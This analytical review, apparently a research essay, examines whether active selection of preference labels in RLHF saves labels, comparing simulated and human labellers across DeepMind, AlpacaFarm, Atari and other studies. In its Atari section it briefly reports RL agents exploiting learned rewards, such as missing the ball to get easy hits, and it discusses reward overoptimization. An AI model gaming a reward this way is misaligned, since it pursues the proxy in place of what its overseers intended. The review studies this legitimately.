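An error of about a sixth in one exponent is enough to lower b₁/b₂ from 2.18 to 1.8, which removes three quarters of the projected savings. Such an error would be easy to make. At any win rate that both methods reach, b₁/b₂ equals the ratio of the slopes of their curves when the number of labels is on a logarithmic scale. Suppose doubling the labels adds 1 point to the baseline's win rate and 2.2 points to the new method's. If the new method gained 1.8 points instead, only 0.4 points less, the savings would fall from a thousandfold to 230-fold. A win rate measured on 1,000 prompts can have a standard error of up to 1.6 points. Using the same prompts for both methods and fitting whole curves reduces the error, but the researchers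 give no margin of error for the projection.

The projection also extends far beyond the study's data, which end at 200,000 labels. The thousandfold figure depends on how offline RLHF would perform with a billion labels.

The formula assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If offline RLHF levelled off at a win rate of 75 percent, it could never match a method that reached 76 percent, so the savings would be infinite even though the models differed by only one percentage point. If the new method levelled off instead, its savings would shrink with every label it added. The thousandfold figure would hold for people only if their choices gave nearly the same ratio of exponents as the simulator's.

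### Earlier claims

Asghari and colleagues describe the savings in earlier work on active selection as twofold to fivefold. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu) matched DPO with about half as many labels. But two years before Asghari and colleagues' paper, some of the same DeepMind researchers had reported a tenfold saving. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), they needed about a tenth as many labels to match what random selection achieved with 30,000.

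This older result is better evidence for active selection than the 2026 one, because the baseline also learned online. Only the reward model learned from the labels, while the language model, Gemini Nano, stayed fixed. Gemini Nano generated 100 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. All the methods updated the reward model after every 32 labels, so they differed from the baseline mainly in which response pairs they chose for labeling. The simulator was again a larger reward model, which agreed with people's choices in about 75 percent of test comparisons.

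However, the set-up gave active selection a lot of room to help. The evaluation depended on finding the best of 100 responses, and two responses drawn at random rarely include the best ones. A language model that improves during training produces more good responses, so random pairs become more useful.

Double Thompson sampling performed best in 2024. It draws two heads at random from an ensemble of ten and takes the response each one scores highest, so both responses have some chance of being the best. The variance rule did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it used labels on uncertainties that didn't matter, such as exactly how bad a poor response was. The 2026 study nevertheless used the variance rule. The sixteen responses in that study came from a model that was improving, so there may have been fewer poor responses to waste labels on.

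The 2024 study also projected that the savings might reach several orders of magnitude with billions of labels. But all of its performance curves appeared to level off, which the researchers attributed to the limited capacity of their reward models. The formula in the 2026 study does not include any leveling off.

If savings grow with the number of labels, small experiments should find small savings. Applying the 2026 formula backwards from tenfold savings at 20,000 labels gives 4.4-fold savings at 10,000 and about twofold at 5,000. Reports of twofold to fivefold savings are therefore consistent with the larger claim, but they don't support the extrapolation.

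A poor selection rule can waste comparisons for a long time. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) analyzed methods that favor responses whose scores might turn out to be high. One of their examples has only three possible responses, and the best one is missing from the first comparison. The data then leave it uncertain how the other two compare with the best one, so the method keeps generating those two and comparing them with each other, which never resolves the uncertainty. Li and Yan prove that this can last for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the largest possible score to the strength of the KL penalty. With a ratio of 10, the chance of being stuck for 11,000 rounds is at least 16 percent.

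### Newer results

Several studies from 2026 also report savings, but none comes close to a thousandfold. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, then chose two of the answers for an LLM judge to compare. It matched or beat fixed ways of choosing pairs with as little as a sixth of the labels. Its best rules picked pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and they did better than rules like DeepMind's two, which select for uncertainty or for likely winners. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also report that their selection methods consistently beat existing ones.

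In the most recent result, from November, the number of labels was roughly halved. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, trained an ensemble of reward models alongside the language model and had each member vote for the best of twenty responses to a prompt. The simulator labelled a pair of those responses if the members disagreed, and otherwise the ensemble supplied the label. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this took 18,300 simulator labels, compared with 38,400 for online DPO, which draws fresh pairs from the current model.

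To check that the savings didn't come only from using free labels, the researchers sent the same share of prompts to the simulator but chose them at random. This lowered the win rate at every label count. Disagreement within the ensemble was therefore a useful guide to which prompts needed outside labels, at least with a simulator that, unlike people, never changes its answer.

Singhal and colleagues also had a separate LLM judge evaluate the models on a benchmark that corrects for such judges' preference for long answers. With the 8-billion-parameter model, online DPO reached a win rate of 40.5 percent using 38,400 labels, and AERO reached 40.6 percent using 6,600, almost a sixfold saving. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, online DPO reached 12.9 percent using 64,000 labels, and AERO reached 13.6 percent using 6,800, a more than ninefold saving. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model,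 AERO matched online DPO's best result using between a seventh and just under half of the labels. Most of these win rates come from single runs, and the savings depend on small differences between them. The same experiment could support a claim of twofold or ninefold savings, depending on where one measures them.

### When random selection was as good

Oh and colleagues compared active and random selection within online DPO, so both methods learned online. They trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The labels came from three reward models of differing quality and from three sizes of GPT-5. The researchers kept the number of labels fixed and ran each combination three times.

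Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 comparisons, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The largest gap among those six was for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had a win rate of 85 percent after random selection and 66 percent after active selection. Many of the other differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The results rule out a consistent advantage for this kind of active selection, but they don't show that random selection is always better.

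The study also found that win rates can rise while a model gets worse. Under the weakest reward model, random selection gave the Qwen model a win rate of 98 percent on the harmlessness prompts, while its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning fell by 5 percentage points. By step 500, all sixteen responses sampled from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model were empty, yet its win rate had passed 70 percent. Asghari and colleagues measured success only by win rate, which would not reveal such a decline.

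Active selection sometimes prevented this kind of collapse. Under the weakest reward model, the Gemma model lost 12 points of benchmark accuracy on average after random selection on the harmlessness prompts, but only 0.4 after active selection. On general instructions, though, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost 9 points after active selection and gained 1 after random selection. Individual runs varied too much to conclude from these averages that active selection generally protects against collapse.

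Active selection is also slower, though its lack of any consistent gain is the more serious problem. Each cycle of selecting, labelling and training took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. Oh and colleagues argue that this makes even a small gain hard to justify. That is true when labels are nearly free, as they are in a simulation. But if people supplied the labels, saving one label per cycle would cover the extra computation. At a processor rental price of, say, $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents, while one human label costs about a dollar or more.

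*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a similar failure on a simpler task, detecting hate speech on TikTok. None of four active selection strategies reliably beat random sampling, whether people or language models had labelled the examples. The task involves classifying single texts instead of comparing responses, so the result provides little direct evidence about RLHF, but it does show that active selection can also fail with human labels.

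### Why the two studies disagree

The two 2026 studies probably got different results because they used very different selection rules. Learning online is unlikely to explain the whole tenfold saving, because online RLHF in the DeepMind study, which chose its pairs at random, did worse than information-directed exploration.

| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained | Gemma, 9 billion parameters | Four models, 1.7 to 7 billion parameters |
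| Training method | Reinforcement learning with a reward model | DPO, without a separate reward model |
| Active selection | The pair on which 100 heads disagree most | Prompts with the most unpredictable responses, then pairs with the largest predicted gap |
| Main comparison | Offline RLHF | Online DPO with random selection |
| Training data | 200,000 prompts | 10,000 examples per setting |
| Source of labels | One reward model | Three reward models and three sizes of GPT-5 |

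Oh and colleagues tested a rule that first selects the prompts on which the language model's own responses are least predictable. Responses can be unpredictable even when the model can predict which ones people prefer. A request for a poem, for example, has countless good answers, so any one of them is improbable. The rule then picks the pairs of responses with the largest predicted difference in quality. If all 100 heads in the DeepMind system gave one response a 95 percent chance of winning, this rule would favor the pair, while the variance rule would skip it. If the heads split evenly between 90 and 10 percent, the average predicted difference would be zero, so this rule would skip the pair and the variance rule would favor it.

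Predicted differences can be useful, since Melikidze and colleagues got their best results with them. But they used an ensemble to estimate the scores and could choose among responses from 30 models of very different ability. Oh and colleagues chose among responses from a single model, and they suspect these are informative enough that random pairs already teach the model most of what it can learn. They tested only one active method and say that others might do better. Singhal and colleagues also used online DPO but measured disagreement within an ensemble, and their positive results suggest that the ensemble matters more than the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning.

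The amount of data may also matter. Oh and colleagues used 10,000 examples per setting, and at that scale even the DeepMind formula predicts a combined saving of only about fourfold. Part of that saving comes from learning online, which both methods they compared already did. Running both selection rules on the same model, with the same simulator and up to 200,000 labels, could separate these explanations without any human labels. It would not show whether people's choices would give the same savings.

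## How do people's labels differ from simulated ones?

Noisier labels change the label savings only if they slow one method more than the other. The same is true of other differences between people and simulators: people disagree with one another, their choices depend on circumstances, and they need time to read.

### Random error

Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold-model score as preferred, so a single label shows which response scored higher, however small the gap. They also tried drawing labels at random, but this gave noisier results. Asghari and colleagues drew their labels at random, so one label on a close pair reveals very little about which response scored higher.

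If two scores differ by 0.2, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the better response a 55 percent chance of winning. After n labels, its share of wins has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the chance of winning. Its expected lead over 50 percent equals two standard errors when

n = 4p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

For p = 0.55, n is about 400 labels. When the gap is small, n is roughly 16 divided by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of labels needed. Nobody would buy 400 labels for one pair, so a reward model has to get equivalent evidence from many similar pairs.

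People also make mistakes. Suppose a labeller records the wrong choice with probability η, whatever the pair. The chance that the label favors the better response is then

p′ = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2η)(p − 0.5)

Flipping each label with probability η multiplies the lead over 50 percent by 1 − 2η. For near-ties, the variance p′(1 − p′), where p′ is the win rate after flipping, stays close to 0.25, so the number of labels needed to detect the lead grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)². That factor is 1.6 for an error rate of 10 percent, 4 for the 25 percent that Dubois and colleagues use in AlpacaFarm, and 25 for 40 percent.

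| Gap in scores | Chance that the better response wins | Labels needed | Labels needed with a quarter of them wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 400 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 63 | 263 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 15 | 71 |
| 2.0 | 88% | 3 | 24 |

Uniform errors therefore slow every method by a factor of about four on close pairs and by more on clear ones. They should leave label savings roughly unchanged. If anything, they slow random selection more, since it usually labels more of the clear pairs.

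Switching from deterministic to random labels can change the savings from active selection much more than making some labels wrong does. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and labels on one pair give no information about the others. The scores differ by 1 in 99 pairs and by 0.2 in the last. With deterministic labels, one label settles each pair, so active selection saves nothing. With random labels, the hardest pair needs 400 labels. Giving every pair that many takes 40,000 labels, while an active method that stops labeling each pair once it is settled needs about 1,900, a 21-fold saving. If a quarter of the labels are also wrong, the totals rise to 160,000 and about 8,600, a 19-fold saving.

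*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* proves a general version of this result. With d such pairs and a smallest gap of ε, the number of labels needed grows roughly as d/ε² under nearly even labelling, but as d + 1/ε² under the study's method. The proof treats every label as a fresh random draw, but a person who sees the same pair twice may remember their first answer.

### More errors on close pairs

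People make errors more often on some comparisons than on others. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had asked in the past. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 34 of the 46 pairs (74 percent) where they had called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59 percent) where they had called it "slightly better".

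These rates give a rough estimate of how many more labels are needed when people's answers contain errors. Suppose that each answer departs from a person's settled preference with probability η, independently of the other answer. Two answers then agree with probability A = (1 − η)² + η², so (1 − 2η)² = 2A − 1. The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is then 1/(2A − 1), which is 2.1 for the strong preferences and 5.8 for the slight ones. If active selection yielded only slight preferences and random selection only strong ones, a tenfold reduction in labels in an error-free simulation would shrink to 3.6-fold.

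The 59 percent estimate comes from only 29 pairs, too few to distinguish it from chance. A second answer of "about the same" would also have counted as a change of mind. Still, the researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use and kept only the strong ones for their main experiments, which removed the pairs that many active methods would select.

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested such a method with a gold model as the labeller. A language model generated eight responses to each instruction, which form 28 pairs. Labelling the pair with the smallest predicted gap produced better models than labelling a random pair, and labelling the pair with the largest gap produced worse ones. They also ranked 20,000 pairs by predicted gap. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the smallest gaps to a training set of the other 15,000 improved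 the results, while adding the 5,000 with the largest gaps to the rest made them worse.

People might label those closest 5,000 pairs least reliably, although they may find it easy to choose between two responses that the model predicted to be close. The model's predicted gaps were a poor guide to the real ones, since its predictions matched the gold model's choices on about 55 percent of the pairs it predicted to be close and on only 61 to 63 percent of those it predicted to be far apart.

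Other selection rules are less exposed to this problem. The best rules that Melikidze and colleagues found pick pairs with large predicted gaps, which people should label more consistently. The DeepMind variance rule picks pairs on which the reward model's heads disagree, and people may or may not label those consistently. In one of the study's examples, the prompt contains an article about a 1933 order against hoarding gold and asks for the main reason behind it. Both responses in the pair with the highest variance give the same reason, but one adds an explanation in bullet points and the other quotes the article. People could easily disagree about which is better. With enough labels, though, all the heads should predict a probability near 50 percent for such a pair, and the rule would stop picking pairs like it.

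Some evidence suggests that models and people find the same items difficult. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with people who had labelled the same texts. When two people had disagreed about a text, the models agreed with a third person much less often. The models also disagreed more with one another on those texts, so a rule that selects texts on which models disagree would tend to pick them. However, these were separate language models classifying texts, not heads of one reward model comparing responses.

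The evidence on comparisons is mixed. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people and an LLM judge which of two arguments was more persuasive. The correlation between the judge's choices and the share of people who preferred each argument was 0.49 overall and 0.66 for pairs that the judge had rated far apart. But the judge matched individual people's choices about equally well whether it had rated the arguments close together or far apart.

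Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, provide a more direct measurement. Nine or ten freelance workers labelled the same 3,000 texts in each of three datasets, and the researchers then ran eight selection methods on the recorded labels. One of these, entropy selection, asks about the texts whose category the model is least sure of. Their counts show that workers labelled fewer of those texts correctly than of randomly selected ones:

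| Texts | Correct labels, random selection | Correct labels, entropy selection |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 71% | 66% |
| Consumer complaints | 72% | 67% |
| Film plots | 57% | 50% |

The differences are modest and come from only three runs, but they are all in the same direction. On news articles, the classifier trained with entropy selection also did poorly.

Methods that asked several workers about the same text tended to do better. On film plots, the best method asked about only four texts per round, compared with 20 for random selection, but it got the right label for three of the four. A deterministic simulator would make this method look wasteful, because a second label would always repeat the first. But asking more people doesn't help when they all make the same mistake. For 89 of the 3,000 news articles, every worker's label differed from the dataset's. One of these articles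 reported a survey of currency traders. Nine workers labeled it business and one labeled it sports, but the dataset's label was world news.

Whether extra errors on close pairs reduce the savings also depends on the goal. In the example with 100 pairs, they would increase the savings, because both methods need more labels to settle the close pair, but only one also uses that many on every other pair. Training a language model usually doesn't require settling close pairs, since it matters little which of two almost equally good responses scores higher. Labels on such pairs are then both unreliable and of little use.

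Even so, a method that favors close pairs can succeed with human labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* tested one on Anthropic's dataset of people's choices between more and less helpful or harmless responses. Averaged over 50 runs, training on the pairs it chose predicted held-out choices more accurately than training on pairs chosen at random or by four other methods. The method scores each pair by subtracting the predicted gap from the uncertainty about that gap, so it stops choosing a close pair once it has enough evidence about it. The paper trained only a linear scoring layer on top of a fixed language model, so the result may not extend to full RLHF. It does suggest that human error will reduce the number of labels saved by favoring close pairs, though not necessarily to zero.

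### Choices that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model

People's labels may not follow the formula that a reward model assumes. In the DeepMind study, the simulator and the reward model both used the Bradley–Terry formula, so the reward model started with the correct formula and only had to learn the scores.

The Bradley–Terry formula has some support from psychology as a model of one person choosing between two options. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick choices, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that this model gives Bradley–Terry probabilities if one ignores how long the choice takes. But the formula can fail when the labels come from people with different preferences.

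Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer response A by 2 points and 40 percent prefer B by 4. On average, people favor B by 0.4 points. But A wins 54 percent of the comparisons, so a reward model trained on everyone's labels would score A about 0.14 points higher than B. According to the same study, neither RLHF nor DPO necessarily ranks responses by their average value to people. Establishing that A wins more often would also take about 780 labels, even though everyone in this group has a clear preference.

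Human annotators can disagree severely. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) asked annotators to compare texts from models that reason before answering and models that don't. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, averaged 0.07. One annotator favored the reasoning models 70 to 80 percent of the time on most qualities, while another preferred them overall in only 37 percent of comparisons. The annotators seemed to weigh the qualities differently rather than choose carelessly. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, two people agreed on the more persuasive argument 56 percent of the time. If we treat the minority view as error, the formula 1/(2A − 1), with A = 0.56, gives about eight times as many labels as a unanimous group would need.

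Disagreement of this kind may explain a failure of active selection with human labels. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared random selection with active selection, which picks the comparisons whose answers should reveal most about the reward. They used simulated control tasks with 68 labels per run, and tried five ways of estimating the model's uncertainty. Active selection beat random selection with four of the five when a program supplied the labels, 5 to 15 percent of them wrong, but with none when a crowd of people supplied them. No method predicted the crowd's choices well.

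Zhou and Biyik suggest that the crowd's labels mixed several preferences, which their methods were not designed to handle. But the experiment didn't rule out other explanations, such as people making more errors or judging the clips by something other than the programmed reward. The savings in simulation still clearly did not transfer to the crowd's labels, although the tasks were very different from language tasks.

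When people differ, a project needs enough people as well as enough labels. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) had 39 people in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. They tried to predict the views of about half the group from a few members of the other half. When they reduced the answers to two options, a trained model needed almost as many people as simple averaging did. It needed 44 percent fewer people than averaging did with five options, and 54 percent fewer with eleven. If labels record only the winner, there seem to be few alternatives to asking more people. An experiment with one reward model as the labeller can't show how many people a project would need.

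Differences between people can also produce group preferences that no set of scores fits. Suppose three people rank three responses as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts a 50 percent chance in each comparison, when the majority's choice actually wins 67 percent of the time. More labels would not correct this. In the DeepMind system, all the heads would eventually predict 50 percent, and these comparisons would count as settled under the variance rule.

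People's labels can also depend on what they believe about the agent's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who expects the car to drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road, while someone who expects mistakes will prefer the detour. In the paper's experiment with people, changing participants' beliefs about the agent's abilities changed their preferences. A reward model's scores don't depend on such beliefs. If labellers noticed a language model improving during online training, their standards might change in a way that no fixed simulator would reproduce.

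When labels fit the Bradley–Terry model poorly, every method that relies on the model performs worse, including the random baseline. The harm can be greater for active selection, which also uses the model to choose which comparisons to label. If the model makes wrong predictions with high confidence, active selection may stop choosing the comparisons that would reveal the error, while random selection will still include some of them. Active selection is therefore likely to save fewer labels, but none of these studies measures how many fewer in full RLHF.

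### Cost and delay

Most simulated studies count labels as if each took the same effort. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, since some pairs are harder to judge than others. People probably take longer to judge close pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews experiments on food choices and risky decisions in which people generally chose more slowly when they were nearly indifferent than when they had a strong preference.

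Active selection can slow people's labelling. *dopanim* (2024) recorded how long people took to label photographs of animals that are easy to mistake for one another. On average, people took almost a second longer on the images for which a model's predictions were least certain than on randomly selected ones. Comparing two long responses is a very different task, so the extra time could be much larger or smaller.

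The task itself makes a bigger difference. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people took just under a minute on average, not counting long pauses, to judge how helpful or harmless a response was. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took about seven minutes to compare two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. Short texts are much cheaper to label. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, people labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for $416, or about 8 cents each.

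If people take 50 percent longer to label the selected pairs, a tenfold saving in labels becomes a 6.7-fold saving in time (10 ÷ 1.5), and a twofold saving becomes 1.3-fold. Extra reading time alone could therefore eliminate a small saving but is unlikely to eliminate a large one.

Asking annotators for more information can also save time per training pair. In the study of long answers, some annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked, and a language model rewrote the disliked ones. Annotating each pair of answers this way took 455 seconds instead of 419, but it produced about ten training pairs instead of one. Simulated studies that count only choices between two responses can't show this saving.

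Delay is a greater threat to the DeepMind result. With 64 labels per update, information-directed exploration needs 313 rounds to collect 20,000 labels. At a minute per label, one person would need about an hour per round. Sixty-four people could finish in a few minutes, but only if all were available whenever a new batch arrived. According to Yang and colleagues, the developers of Llama 2 and Claude collected human labels in weekly batches. At one round a week, 313 rounds would take six years.

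A developer on a weekly schedule would have to use much larger batches, and the models would learn from older responses. Asghari and colleagues say that more frequent updates improve performance. Their periodic method makes its first update after 25,600 labels, which is more than information-directed exploration needed in total to match offline RLHF. They don't report results for batch sizes in between, such as 2,000 labels. Until someone tests those, the tenfold saving applies only to developers who can get a new batch of labels almost immediately.

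## What happened when the same experiments were run with people?

A few research groups have run the same method with both simulated and human labels, which is the most direct test of whether results transfer from one to the other. The earliest experiments used simulated robots and Atari games, where a programmed score defined success, and later ones used language models, where people's judgments did.

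### Robots and games in 2017

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight robotics tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, taking three to five seconds per pair. In parallel runs, the synthetic oracle labelled clips by the reward they had earned.

On the robotics tasks, the researchers compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 oracle labels. Depending on the task, a human label was worth between half and one oracle label. On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human labels did as well as 5,500 oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 oracle labels. The worst result was in Q*bert, where the agent trained on human labels never beat the first level. The researchers suggest that short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

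Feedback from people worked better than the oracle's on two tasks. For a simulated robot called Ant, the researchers had asked contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this helped more than a similar bonus in the programmed reward. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom does anything the oracle would reward. The contractors tended to favor any progress towards passing cars. Rewarding steps towards a goal is called reward shaping.

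These comparisons are rough. Each human result comes from a single run, while the oracle results are averages of three or five. The researchers also brought the oracle closer to people in the robotics tasks by removing the original rewards' penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints, because people can't see torque in a video clip.

Much like Asghari and colleagues in 2026, Christiano and colleagues also used active selection based on disagreement within an ensemble of three reward models. But they compared it with random selection only when the oracle supplied the labels, and on some tasks it made the results worse.

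### Why human labels failed in three games

Human labels did less well in a follow-up the next year. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games. The agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then learned from up to 6,800 labels, about nine hours' work for one person. Human labels gave better results than the oracle's only in Beamrider. They gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and similar results in most of the other games.

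To find out why, the researchers compared the rewards the agents had learned with the games' own scores. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers had cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labellers had punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. They also favored clips in which an agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this trapped agents in unproductive, repetitive behavior. Reward shaping by labellers had helped in Enduro a year earlier, so its effect is hard to predict even when it is known to be happening.

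The labellers also made mistakes on 5 to 10 percent of pairs. Ibarz and colleagues tested how much this mattered by adding random mistakes to the oracle's labels. At those rates the mistakes did little harm in most games but serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Adding random errors to a simulator can therefore reproduce part of the human result in that game. It can't reproduce the effect of the labellers' interest in hitting the ball, because that interest pushed the agent consistently in one direction.

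Timing may have contributed too. The oracle labelled new clips after each of the 500 rounds of training, while people labelled them about every six hours, or once every 12 rounds. Each experiment was again run only once with people, so luck could account for some of the differences.

Both studies measured success by the game's score, which gave the oracle an advantage. If the labellers wanted something other than points, their labels counted as worse, even if the agent did what they wanted. With language models, people's preferences are the target instead, so any departure from them is the simulator's error.

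A small number of oracle labels was enough to solve Pong, but with human labels the agent still improved significantly when the number of labels doubled from 3,400 to 6,800. Anyone who had used the oracle result to plan a project with human labellers would have bought far too few labels.

Ibarz and colleagues also reported that starting from the expert's recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. But the agents without recordings learned only from the oracle, so the researchers had no human baseline for this claim. They dropped active selection because choosing clips by ensemble uncertainty, as in the 2017 study, did no better than choosing them uniformly at random and slowed training.

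### Two pipelines for language models

Neither Atari study could show whether a simulator ranks methods correctly, because each ran only one method with human labels. Dubois and colleagues designed AlpacaFarm to answer that question for language models. They built two complete pipelines, one in which language models labelled the training pairs and judged the results, and one in which people did both.

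Both pipelines started from the same model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from Meta that the researchers had trained on 10,000 example responses. Both also used the same 10,000 instructions, and their labels were comparisons between pairs of that model's responses. To evaluate each finished system, the judges compared its answers to 805 other instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

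From a group of 34 crowdworkers, the researchers chose the 16 who agreed with their judgments more than 70 percent of the time. The human training labels cost $3,000, and each human evaluation cost $242. The researchers also made 13 simulated annotators by varying the language model, the format of the prompt and the examples in it. They flipped a quarter of the simulated training labels at random to imitate people's inconsistency. They did not flip labels when evaluating models, since uniform noise does not change the models' ranking.

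The two pipelines ranked the systems in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean identical orders). However, this figure includes ready-made models such as GPT-4, for which only the judge differed between the pipelines. Those models also varied so much in quality that even a poor judge could tell them apart. GPT-4 had a simulated win rate of 79 percent, while the original LLaMA model had 11 percent.

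Without the ready-made models, the correlation is 0.94, based on six systems. Two of these had learned only from example responses and used no preference labels. The other four came out in the same order in both pipelines:

| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate | Simulated gain | Human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% | +8.3 | +6.4 |
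| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% | −0.1 | −6.4 |
| Supervised model, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% | +2.5 | −3.6 |
| Supervised model, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 |

The gains are in percentage points over the supervised model that all four methods started from. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Expert iteration trains the model on responses that best-of-n sampling selects, and Binary FeedME trains it on the preferred response in each labelled pair.

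The simulated pipeline predicted PPO's gain almost exactly. It was much less accurate for Binary FeedME, which seemed harmless in simulation but made the model clearly worse when people supplied the labels. Expert iteration gained five points in simulation but hardly any with people.

Some of these discrepancies may be chance. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the difference between two gains has a standard error of about 3.4, if we treat the errors as independent. The 6.3-point discrepancy for Binary FeedME is just under two standard errors, and the 3.8-point discrepancy for expert iteration is about one. With people, PPO's 4.4-point lead over best-of-1024 is also under two standard errors, so even the order of the top two methods is uncertain.

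In the earlier example, where the baseline gains one point each time its labels double, an error of 3.8 points would change the estimated label savings by a factor of 14. AlpacaFarm did not test label savings, though, because every method had the same 10,000 labelled pairs.

The study's design also limited what it could learn from people. Dubois and colleagues tuned the methods in simulation first, then used the results to choose which hyperparameters to try with human labels. They left two methods that did poorly in simulation out of the human evaluation, so they couldn't have found that either works well with people. They also have no human results for DPO, which tied with PPO in simulation.

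The pipelines may agree partly because both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred longer outputs, which the better-performing methods produced. The supervised model's responses averaged 278 characters, while those from best-of-16 averaged 570. People even preferred the small PPO model to ChatGPT, probably because the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short. A simulator with the same bias as people will rank such methods correctly, but it may do worse with methods that improve answers without lengthening them.

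### A simulator that was too consistent

AlpacaFarm's clearest failure to transfer to people came with a simpler simulator, which replaced the 13 simulated annotators with a single GPT-4 prompt and removed the random label flips. A person whose own vote was not counted agreed with the majority of human labellers in 66 percent of cases. The prompt agreed with that majority in 65 percent, so by that measure it was about as good a stand-in as another person.

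With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as PPO ran longer or best-of-n sampled more responses. The pool of 13 simulated annotators reproduced this overoptimization, but the single GPT-4 prompt did not. The single prompt also ranked best-of-1024 well ahead of PPO, whereas people gave PPO the higher win rate. A developer who relied on the single GPT-4 prompt could have chosen the wrong method and optimized it for too long.

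Dubois and colleagues think the reason is that GPT-4 was too consistent. A single label disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source 35 percent of the time for people, 43 percent for the pool with random flips and 10 percent for the GPT-4 prompt. Inconsistent labels produce a less accurate reward model, which leaves more errors for optimization to exploit. Random flips alone seemed to bring back overoptimization, and it was strongest when the flips were combined with varied annotators.

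Noise can't be the whole explanation, since Gao and colleagues found overoptimization with labels that contained no random error. Their proxies were smaller than the gold model, and the researchers optimized against them very hard, which may have been enough to cause overoptimization without noise. The right amount of noise for a simulator may therefore depend on the models and the number of labels, so a flip rate that works for a 7-billion-parameter model with 10,000 labels might not work in another setup.

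### Realistic labels trained a worse model

Simulated labels can predict how a method will perform with human labels and still be bad labels to train on. Dubois and colleagues had people judge PPO models trained on three sources of labels:

| Source of training labels | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Pool of 13 annotators with random flips | 43% |
| None (the supervised starting model) | 44% |

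Training on labels from the more faithful simulator thus produced the worse model. PPO with the pool's labels had gained about ten points over the starting model in simulated evaluation, but it showed no gain when people judged it. The matching gains of 10.1 and 10.8 points in the earlier table belong to two different models, each judged by the kind of annotator that had supplied its training labels. The finding that PPO improves a model by about ten points, as judged by the kind of annotator that supplied the labels, therefore held for people as well as in simulation, but the gain of the model trained in simulation did not carry over to human evaluation.

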